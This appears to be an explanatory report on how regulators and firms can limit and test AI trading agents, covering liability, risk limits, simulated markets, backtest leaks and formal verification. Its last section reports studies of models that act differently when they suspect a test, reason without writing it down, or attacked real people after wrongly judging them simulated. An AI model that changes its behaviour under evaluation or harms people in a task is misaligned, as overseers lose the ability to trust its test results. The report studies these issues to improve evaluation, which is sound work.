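The EU's AI Act adds few limits on trading agents. It imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, but ESMA notes that this category does not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading. An AI system that deals directly with the public may still have to disclose that it is an AI.

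### Who is responsible for a customer's agent?

Suppose a customer connects Claude to a brokerage account, and Claude mistakes an old news article for a new one and buys shares. The customer wrote the instructions, the AI company trained the model, and the broker sent the order to the exchange.

Under US law, the broker must run the checks in Rule 15c3-5 on this order, and it cannot delegate the financial checks to the customer or the AI company. But those checks are meant to limit the broker's exposure. If the account holds $1,700 and the customer cannot borrow, the broker risks very little, and the agent can lose most of the money without reaching any threshold. Robinhood's position that customers are solely responsible for their agents concerns this loss, which Rule 15c3-5 doesn't address.

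EU law places more responsibility on the broker if the client has direct electronic access, meaning the client's orders go to the exchange under the broker's trading code. The broker must apply its own controls to every order, whatever controls the client has. If the client is not a regulated firm, the broker alone is responsible for making sure the client's trading complies with the rules. The broker must investigate the client's strategies and systems before giving it access, and ensure that any outside trading software has controls equivalent to those in RTS 6.

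These duties would be demanding for a broker that let thousands of customers connect language models, but a retail agent that asks the broker to place an order may not have direct access in this sense. ESMA's guidance on another arrangement seems closer to this case. When one firm's algorithm generates an order and a second firm executes it, the second firm counts as trading by algorithm and must comply with RTS 6. By the same reasoning, a retail broker would have to run the checks on a customer's agent, but it is unclear whether guidance about two firms extends to a private customer.

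An agent's trading would probably still count as algorithmic if the customer had to approve each trade. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software determines any detail of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person then has to authorise it.

None of these rules settles whether the customer can recover the money. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, considers accountability, liability and compensation unresolved. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. RTS 6 already requires firms to trace each order to an algorithm and to a client, if there is one. But if a customer switches models or rewrites the agent's instructions, the broker may still see only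 the customer's account. Some financial institutions have responded by restricting third parties' automated access to accounts.

In July 2026, US lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of agentic trading and its effect on investor protections after Robinhood released its tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). These questions may lead to new rules, but they impose no duty on brokers.

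### Can a person approve every action?

UK firms follow a version of RTS 6 that the country kept after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of trading firms' compliance with it. The law firm CMS reports that most firms in the sample understood their obligations but that their compliance varied significantly. The review added no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys, another law firm.

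In January 2026 a parliamentary committee accused the FCA and the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. In June the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA was rethinking its role.

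The Bank offered the most specific ideas six days later. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that relying on a person to check every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic" and that regulators might need better ways to assign responsibility. She was referring to agents that shop and make payments as well as those that trade. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

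A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October suggests that firms are already giving agents some freedom. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control. In answer to another question, 46% said they had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so the share of firms that let an agent trade is probably much smaller.

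Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She also asked whether designers could build public policy objectives into the goals of trading agents. She presented both ideas as questions for research rather than formal proposals.

A market-wide guardrail could pause all trading or stop only AI agents. A general pause would follow a large price move, as exchange halts do now, but would apply across several exchanges at once. Exchanges would not need to identify AI orders, though the pause would come only after prices had moved. Stopping only AI agents would require reliable labels on their orders, and a firm that feared being cut off in a crisis would have a reason not to label its own. Stopping AI market makers could also leave sellers with few buyers,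 as in the 2010 flash crash.

By late November the Bank was more worried, though it had still not proposed a rule. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude or stop offering to trade. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter reports that the committee judged that agents still had only a limited role in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to grow along with agents' authority. The Bank has also contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks.

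### An ordinary order for a bad reason

Two agents could place the earlier order for 2,000 shares at €50.10, one after careful analysis and the other because it has confused the company with a similarly named competitor. The price, size, account and timing would be identical, so every check in the table would give the same result for both.

The second agent can keep losing money without breaking a limit. Suppose it buys the shares and sells them a few minutes later, 20 times a day, losing an average of 0.05%, or about €50, each time. It would lose about €1,000 a day, or €250,000 in a year of 250 trading days. Its position returns to zero after each sale, so it never approaches the €2 million limit.

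The execution throttle might interrupt the agent's trading. If the throttle counts each purchase and sale as one run, the agent reaches the limit of 200 after ten days, having lost about €10,000. An employee then has to turn the system back on, which is a good opportunity to review the results. But the throttle is meant to catch software that repeats itself by mistake, and RTS 6 does not require the employee to consider whether the strategy makes sense. A firm could also include a limit on total losses among its risk thresholds, and the software would then have to block further orders once the agent reached that limit.

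Adjusting the limits to market conditions would narrow the gap a little. RTS 6 requires firms to adapt their risk limits as prices and liquidity change, and ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the effect of their own orders during the day and update their controls accordingly. An agent would then have less room to trade in a turbulent market, but its limits would not change if it misunderstood a calm one.

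### Should rules test an agent's judgement?

One can reply that regulators should limit the damage a trade can do and leave firms to decide which trades are sensible. Markets depend on people disagreeing about prices, so to ban badly judged trades, regulators would have to decide in advance who was right, with less information than the firms and no obvious advantage in forecasting. ESMA already leaves the level of each limit to the firm, because the right level depends on the firm's strategy, the assets it trades and the losses it can tolerate.

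Requiring an agent to give a reason for each order would not help much, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any trade, including one based on a mistake. If regulators approved some kinds of reasons and rejected others, they might also make agents more likely to herd into the same trades.

This reply is convincing for a firm that trades its own money and can survive its losses. It is less convincing for a retail broker, which may earn fees from an agent's trades while the customer bears the losses. But regulators could deal with much of that problem by limiting each customer's losses. For example, they could require brokers to let customers set a maximum total loss and to stop the agent from opening new positions once losses reach that amount. The customer could still lose money through the agent's ignorance, up to the agreed amount, but the broker would not have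 to judge whether the agent understood its trades.

Harm to other traders is harder to limit this way. If 500 agents each sell 2,000 shares after misreading the same headline, they sell a million shares, worth about €50 million, without any of them placing an unusual order. Each broker can see only its own customers' orders, and the exchange, which can see them all, halts trading only after the price has fallen.

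Existing law gives supervisors some basis for asking about an agent's judgement. RTS 6 requires a firm to show that its algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and does not behave in unintended ways. A supervisor could reasonably ask what the algorithm does in conditions it was not tested in, and expect evidence that it stops or reduces its trading without harming the market. The rule would then concern the firm's preparation, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular trade was wise. But the firm would need a test that distinguishes an agent that recognises unfamiliar conditions from one that has learned to stop only in the conditions its testers use.

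## How could anyone verify that an agent will hold back?

To verify that an agent will hold back, a firm has to show that the agent abstains when it should, trades when it should, and does both in conditions it has never encountered. Simulated markets can provide good evidence about the first two. Behavior in new conditions is much harder to test, because a condition is no longer new once someone has used it to adjust the agent.

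### Why profit is a poor test

A reckless agent can make money by luck. Over 100 equal, even-money bets, an agent with no edge finishes ahead about 46% of the time before costs, while an agent that wins 52% of its bets on average finishes ahead about 62% of the time. One profitable account is therefore weak evidence of skill. An agent that never trades loses nothing, so it beats the agent with no edge in about 46% of comparisons without assessing any trade.

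Longer records help, but slowly. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, uses a standard formula for the number of trades needed before an average profit of μ stands two standard errors above zero:

N = (2σ/μ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the profit per trade. If trades gain 1.25% on average with a standard deviation of 6%, it takes 93 trades. If they gain 0.5% with the same standard deviation, it takes 576. Zheng's sample of 322 trading days could include at most 13 trades.

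Comparing an agent's choices with random ones removes some of the effect of luck. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) builds placebo portfolios that keep the date and dollar amount of every purchase and change only the stock. This is a good test of stock-picking, but it cannot show whether the agent should have traded on a given day, because every placebo trades on the same days.

### A test with two markets

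A simulated market avoids these problems because its designer knows which trades have an edge. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

Each of two markets offers 1,000 contracts, one at a time. A contract costs 50 cents plus 2 cents in trading costs, and pays $1 or nothing. The agent can buy it or pass. With each contract, the agent sees how many of 400 earlier contracts of the same type paid out.

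In market A, a fair coin settles every contract, including the earlier ones. Each purchase loses 2 cents on average, so no trade has an edge. In market B, every contract has a 60% chance of paying out, so each purchase gains 8 cents on average. The agent can discover this because about 240 of the 400 earlier contracts will have paid out, compared with about 200 in market A.

Two rates summarise the agent's behaviour:

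unjustified-trade rate = purchases in market A / contracts offered in market A

missed-trade rate = contracts passed up in market B / contracts offered in market B

| Agent | Unjustified trades | Missed trades | Purchase rate in B minus rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trades | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always trades | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Buys 30% of contracts at random | 30% | 70% | 0 points |
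| Buys if at least 220 of the 400 paid out | 2.6% | 1.8% | 95.6 points |

The agent that never trades gets a perfect result in market A and loses the least money there, but it misses all 1,000 good trades in market B. The last column distinguishes judgement from caution because it is zero for any agent that ignores the evidence, however often that agent trades.

The rarer good trades are, the lower an agent's unjustified-trade rate must be for it to make money. If only one contract in 200 has an edge, the last agent in the table will make about 49 good trades and about 255 unjustified ones among 10,000 contracts. The good trades earn $3.92 and the others lose $5.10, so the agent would lose money in such a market even though it looks excellent in the test.

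So far the agent can always work out the answer. To test abstention in the strict sense, the designer can remove the information the agent needs to judge a contract. For example, half of the contracts might have a 60% chance of paying out and half a 40% chance, with no record to tell them apart. Buying one is then unjustified even if it pays out. In a subtler version, the record shows 240 payouts, but the contract carries a notice that the exchange has since changed how it settles contracts. Other contracts should carry an alarming but irrelevant notice, so that an agent cannot pass by refusing every contract with a warning. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, which gives models both true and false reports of severe risk.

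*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same idea outside trading. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair an agent should act on one task and abstain on the other. The main score combines the two decisions. An agent that always refuses gets half of the tasks right but never gets both tasks in a pair right. In 37% of the pairs, the reason to abstain appears only after the agent has started using its tools. This can also happen in trading, where an agent may learn of a withdrawal freeze only while checking its balance.

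### Making sure there is no edge

Invented coin tosses look nothing like a real market, so an agent might behave differently because the data are strange. *How market volatility responds to a preceding price trend* (2026), a study of markets rather than agents, offers a useful alternative, which is to toss a coin for each minute of real trading and, on tails, reverse every price move within that minute. This keeps the calm and violent periods of the original but makes the direction of the next minute unpredictable, so an agent that can trade only at the start of each minute has no edge. The study also planted a known effect in simulated data to check that its methods could detect it.

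The shuffling can distort the data. Tossing a coin for each individual trade in an index fund raised the variance of the fund's two-second price moves 24-fold. An agent that stopped trading in this market might have done so only because it noticed that the data were faulty.

A simulated market can also contain an edge that its designer did not intend. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, built some simulated returns by drawing from a limited pool of past shocks. Some of the forecasting models the agents submitted detected repeated sequences and predicted what came next. Counting these as unjustified claims would have penalised the agents for finding a real pattern, although it would be worthless outside the simulation.

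### The closest published test

Nobody appears to have published a two-market test of agents that place orders, but Liu's main experiment comes close. Liu gave language-model research agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether they could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. The returns contained no signal in 110 samples, while in 80 others one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, a weak signal with a roughly even chance of being detected.

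Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level after accounting for everything they had tried.

| Method | False claims | False claims with the 5% rule | Missed signals | Missed signals with the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 26% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 41% | 94% |
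| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 29% | 85% |
| Conventional statistical test | 8% | – | 44% | – |

If the test had used only samples with no signal, the new sentence would have looked like a complete success. The samples with a signal show that the two GPT models, Sol and Terra, mostly stopped making claims at all. Sol found 6% of the signals and Terra found 15%, while a conventional test with a 1% rate of false claims would have found about 25%. Opus found 45%, compared with 39% for the conventional test at about the same rate of false claims.

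Wording also mattered in the other direction. In a separate experiment on 160 samples, some with signals and some without, Terra claimed success on 34% of samples when told that timing the market was very unlikely to work, and on 87% when told that earlier research had found a real signal. A firm therefore has to test an agent with the instructions its customers will use, which a retail broker can't do in advance if customers write their own.

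Liu's agents wrote conclusions and had no money at stake, so these rates may not carry over to trading. But the experiment shows that the test is practical and that both halves of it are necessary.

### When abstaining is a fault

Software that refuses every trade can look prudent for a long time. Zheng tested a statistical gate that decides whether to adopt a trading strategy, using data with planted signals. At first the gate rejected everything, even signals so strong that it should almost never have missed them. It mistakenly measured each strategy's total return, in which movements of the whole market hid the strategy's own contribution. Once Zheng subtracted the market's return, the gate adopted a real signal at the same strength in 98.3% of runs, with no false adoptions.

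The fault was silent, since an owner would have seen only that the system had found nothing worth doing. Planted signals exposed it immediately.

Zheng also compared the working gate with a coin toss that adopted strategies equally often. For one set of fairly weak signals, picking the best past performer led to a false strategy 24% of the time. The gate adopted a strategy in only 4.7% of 400 runs and never chose a false one, while 20% of the coin toss's adoptions were false. The gate was using real information, although the comparison rests on about 19 adoptions. With strong signals, the gate reduced the number of strategies adopted without any useful benefit.

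### Plotting risk against coverage

The two rates describe an agent at a single cutoff. To see the effect of a stricter cutoff, its owner can plot selective risk against coverage. The plot shows the average error on the trades the agent accepts as the cutoff tightens from accepting every trade to accepting almost none.

Suppose an agent overestimates its edge by 8 cents on average when it makes every possible trade, by 5 cents when it makes only the half it is most confident about, and by 2 cents when it makes only the top fifth. The falling error shows that its uncertainty score is useful. If the error stayed at 8 cents, the score would be useless, and a stricter cutoff would only reduce the number of trades. If the error rose again among the few trades the agent was most confident about, the score would be misleading for those trades. They matter most for an agent that trades rarely, but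 because there are so few of them, their average error is also the hardest to estimate.

A plot made from familiar data may be of very little use for judging unfamiliar conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on engineering data at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the test cases resembled the training data. At the second, they differed from the training data but overlapped with them. At the third, they lay outside the training data, as when a model trained on young concrete had to predict the strength of older concrete.

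At the hardest level, 11 of the 12 methods always gave an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but these intervals contained it only 40% to 75% of the time. The twelfth method could abstain and did so on 85% of cases. Abstaining was mostly sensible, but on the few concrete samples the method did answer, its intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. Whether an adjustment helped on familiar data did not predict whether it would help at the hardest level (rank correlation of 0.04).

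A similar test for a trading agent would leave a whole type of crisis out of its training. The designers might train it on sudden crashes and frozen price feeds, while a separate team tests it on an exchange that halts withdrawals. If the agent fails and the designers fix it, that type of crisis is now part of its training, so the next test needs a different type.

### Replaying past crises

Replaying real crises is an obvious way to test an agent because they contain details that nobody would think to simulate, but a language model may have learned how they ended during training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. For periods after its training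 ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

The same thing happens with single events. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave a GPT-based model only a stock's ticker and the relevant dates. The model correctly predicted the direction of the price move that followed 59.2% of earnings announcements made before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those made after the cutoff.

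An agent that moves to cash in a backtest of February 2020 may be using memorised training data about the crash instead of detecting danger. Hiding names and dates makes this less likely, but a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days is easy to identify without them. Tests on events after the training cutoff avoid the problem, but few crises may have happened since the cutoff, and each new model has a later one.

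The replay software can also show an agent information from the future. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. close can see news published that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news. It gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% when each headline appeared only at its time of publication and orders filled the next morning. An agent tested with the same flaw would appear to stay out of the market just before bad news.

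To check for such leaks, Wang replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and tests whether the agent's earlier inputs stay the same. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. When they were at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in 2026. The check examines the software, so it cannot detect what the model has memorized.

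### Markets that respond

A plain replay of recorded prices leaves out price impact. Wang's benchmark adds a charge for it, equal to the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily volume. With volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2%. This discourages large trades, but the agent's trades don't change the recorded prices, so it can never cause a crash or force anyone's liquidation in the benchmark.

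A simulator in which other traders respond can include these effects, if the responses are realistic. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that their TradeGauntlet simulator falls short of this. Its market always has orders at three price levels, which refill to the same size after each trade. They modeled how prices respond to orders using data on five stocks from one day in 2012, and this does not identify the effect of a trader's own orders. Because the orders always refill, a market maker could withdraw its quotes without leaving anyone unable to trade. A test of whether stopping does harm needs buyers who can disappear, as they did in May 2010.

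### What a clean record can show

If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 250 trading days without a failure, about a year, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's daily failure rate is roughly 1.2%. That record is consistent with an agent that fails on three days a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or 12 years. A single failure in n days raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

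Counting trades instead of days makes the record look longer than it is. An agent that makes ten trades a day has made 2,500 by the end of the year, which would give a bound of 0.12% per trade if they were independent. But if the agent misreads the market one morning, it will probably get several trades wrong. With m trades a day and a correlation of ρ between failures on the same day, the effective number of trials is

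n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 2,500 trades are equivalent to about 455 independent trades, and the bound rises to 0.66%. Naja and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole days instead of single trades, and recommend trusting the day-based result when the two disagree. Barton and colleagues call a result firm only if its uncertainty interval is calculated with each day's trades grouped together.

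Even if trading days are independent, they may not test the situations that matter. A year of calm trading gives no evidence of how an agent would act during a withdrawal freeze. If an agent has held back correctly in five unrelated crises, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in crises is still 45%, assuming that the next crisis resembles those five.

### Starting with small sums

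Real trading reveals problems that simulations leave out, such as rejected orders, delays and missing stop-loss orders. A firm can limit its losses from finding them by releasing an agent in stages. It might start with simulated money, then allow $500 with a maximum loss of $100, and move to $5,000 only after the agent has met conditions set in advance. A firm cannot learn from small trades how large ones would move the price, so the later stages need their own tests.

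An owner who checks the results every day and adds money as soon as they look good is more likely to mistake luck for skill. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) studies rules for promoting a strategy that account for repeated checks. Each strategy has an evidence value that starts at 1 and changes like the capital of a gambler who bets that the strategy works. If the strategy does not work, the chance that its value ever reaches 480 is at most 1 in 480. If 24 strategies are tested and each is promoted only when its value reaches 480, the chance of any false promotion is at most 5%.

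None of the 24 strategies came close to approval under the strict rule on market data, where the highest value was 1.93. Ordinary significance tests, repeated without correction, promoted one in January 2016, but that strategy lost 0.9% a year over the whole period from 2015 to 2026. The strict rule can be very slow to approve a strategy that works, but with an agent that might be reckless, that is probably better than approving one that doesn't.

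The record also applies only to the model and instructions that produced it. OpenAI supplied two of Liu's models under names without version dates. It could have changed them without notice, so Liu repeated the control runs. If a provider replaces an agent's model after 250 clean days, the owner should restart the count.

### What can be proved

Formal verification can establish some claims about a trading agent without sampling, by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. It suits code that checks orders, because the rules are short and exact.

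Take an account that may not spend more than $6,000 on its open positions and may not borrow or sell short. Let S be the money already spent on positions it still holds, and O the most that its unfilled purchase orders could still spend. The gate accepts a new order costing at most v only if

S + O + v ≤ 6,000

The proof checks each event that can change the account:

- A new order adds v to O, and the gate has just confirmed that the total stays within the limit.
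- A completed purchase moves money from O to S, at a price no higher than the order allowed, so the total does not rise.
- A cancelled order lowers O.
- A sale lowers S.

The total starts at zero, and no event can take it above the $6,000 limit, whatever orders the agent writes. A faulty version of the gate might check only S + v. If the agent had already spent $4,000, it could then send two $1,500 orders before either was filled. Each would pass, because $4,000 + $1,500 is within the limit, and the account would end up with $7,000 in positions. Ordinary tests that send one order at a time would miss this error.

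Companies have applied formal verification to real trading software. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) describes using an automated prover on the matching rules of exchanges and private trading venues.

A proof about the gate holds only if every order passes through the gate, the gate's records match the exchange's, and the code in use is the code that someone verified. Knight's limit was not connected to its orders, and somebody at Hygentra switched off the stops. A runtime check can test for such problems while the system is operating. It might compare the gate's records with the exchange's every few seconds and block new positions if they differ. Each morning before trading starts, while the connection to the exchange is closed, it could also send the gate an order that the gate should refuse.

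A firm can prove that the gate blocks every order whose uncertainty score is above a cutoff, but not that the score will be high when the agent misunderstands the market, because nobody has a mathematical definition of misunderstanding a market. Researchers can prove narrow properties of some neural networks, for example that a tiny change to an input will not change the output. An agent with that property could still be consistently wrong, so evidence about its judgement has to come from samples of its behaviour.

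### Agents that suspect a test

Test samples are useful only if the agent behaves the same way outside the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

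A model can consider this and then carry on as usual, so the figure does not show how much its behaviour changes. The evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task included a line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

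Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a tester needs the direction and size of the effect to correct for it.

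Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, so tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one.

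A trading agent's behaviour in a test may therefore depend largely on what it thinks the tester wants. It may pass up trades it would make for a customer if it suspects a test of caution, or take risks it would otherwise avoid if it thinks the simulated account is part of a trading contest. Simulated accounts are often easy to recognise because they tend to start with a round sum and fill every order at the quoted price.

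An agent can also mistake a real account for a simulated one. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was at stake. By that standard, an unjustified trade with simulated money should count against an agent, while restraint with simulated money is weaker evidence in its favour.

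An agent's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it suspected a test. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about 6 minutes. An agent that can do this could also consider, without writing it down, whether its account is real.

A firm can measure the difference more directly by running the same agent on paper accounts and small real ones, assigning each trading opportunity to one or the other at random, and making the two look as similar as possible. Suppose the agent makes 10% of 400 possible trades on paper and 16% of 400 with real money. If the decisions were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 80. The firm should not then rely on the paper results. If the rates matched, the firm could trust the paper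 results more, but only for the market conditions it had tested.
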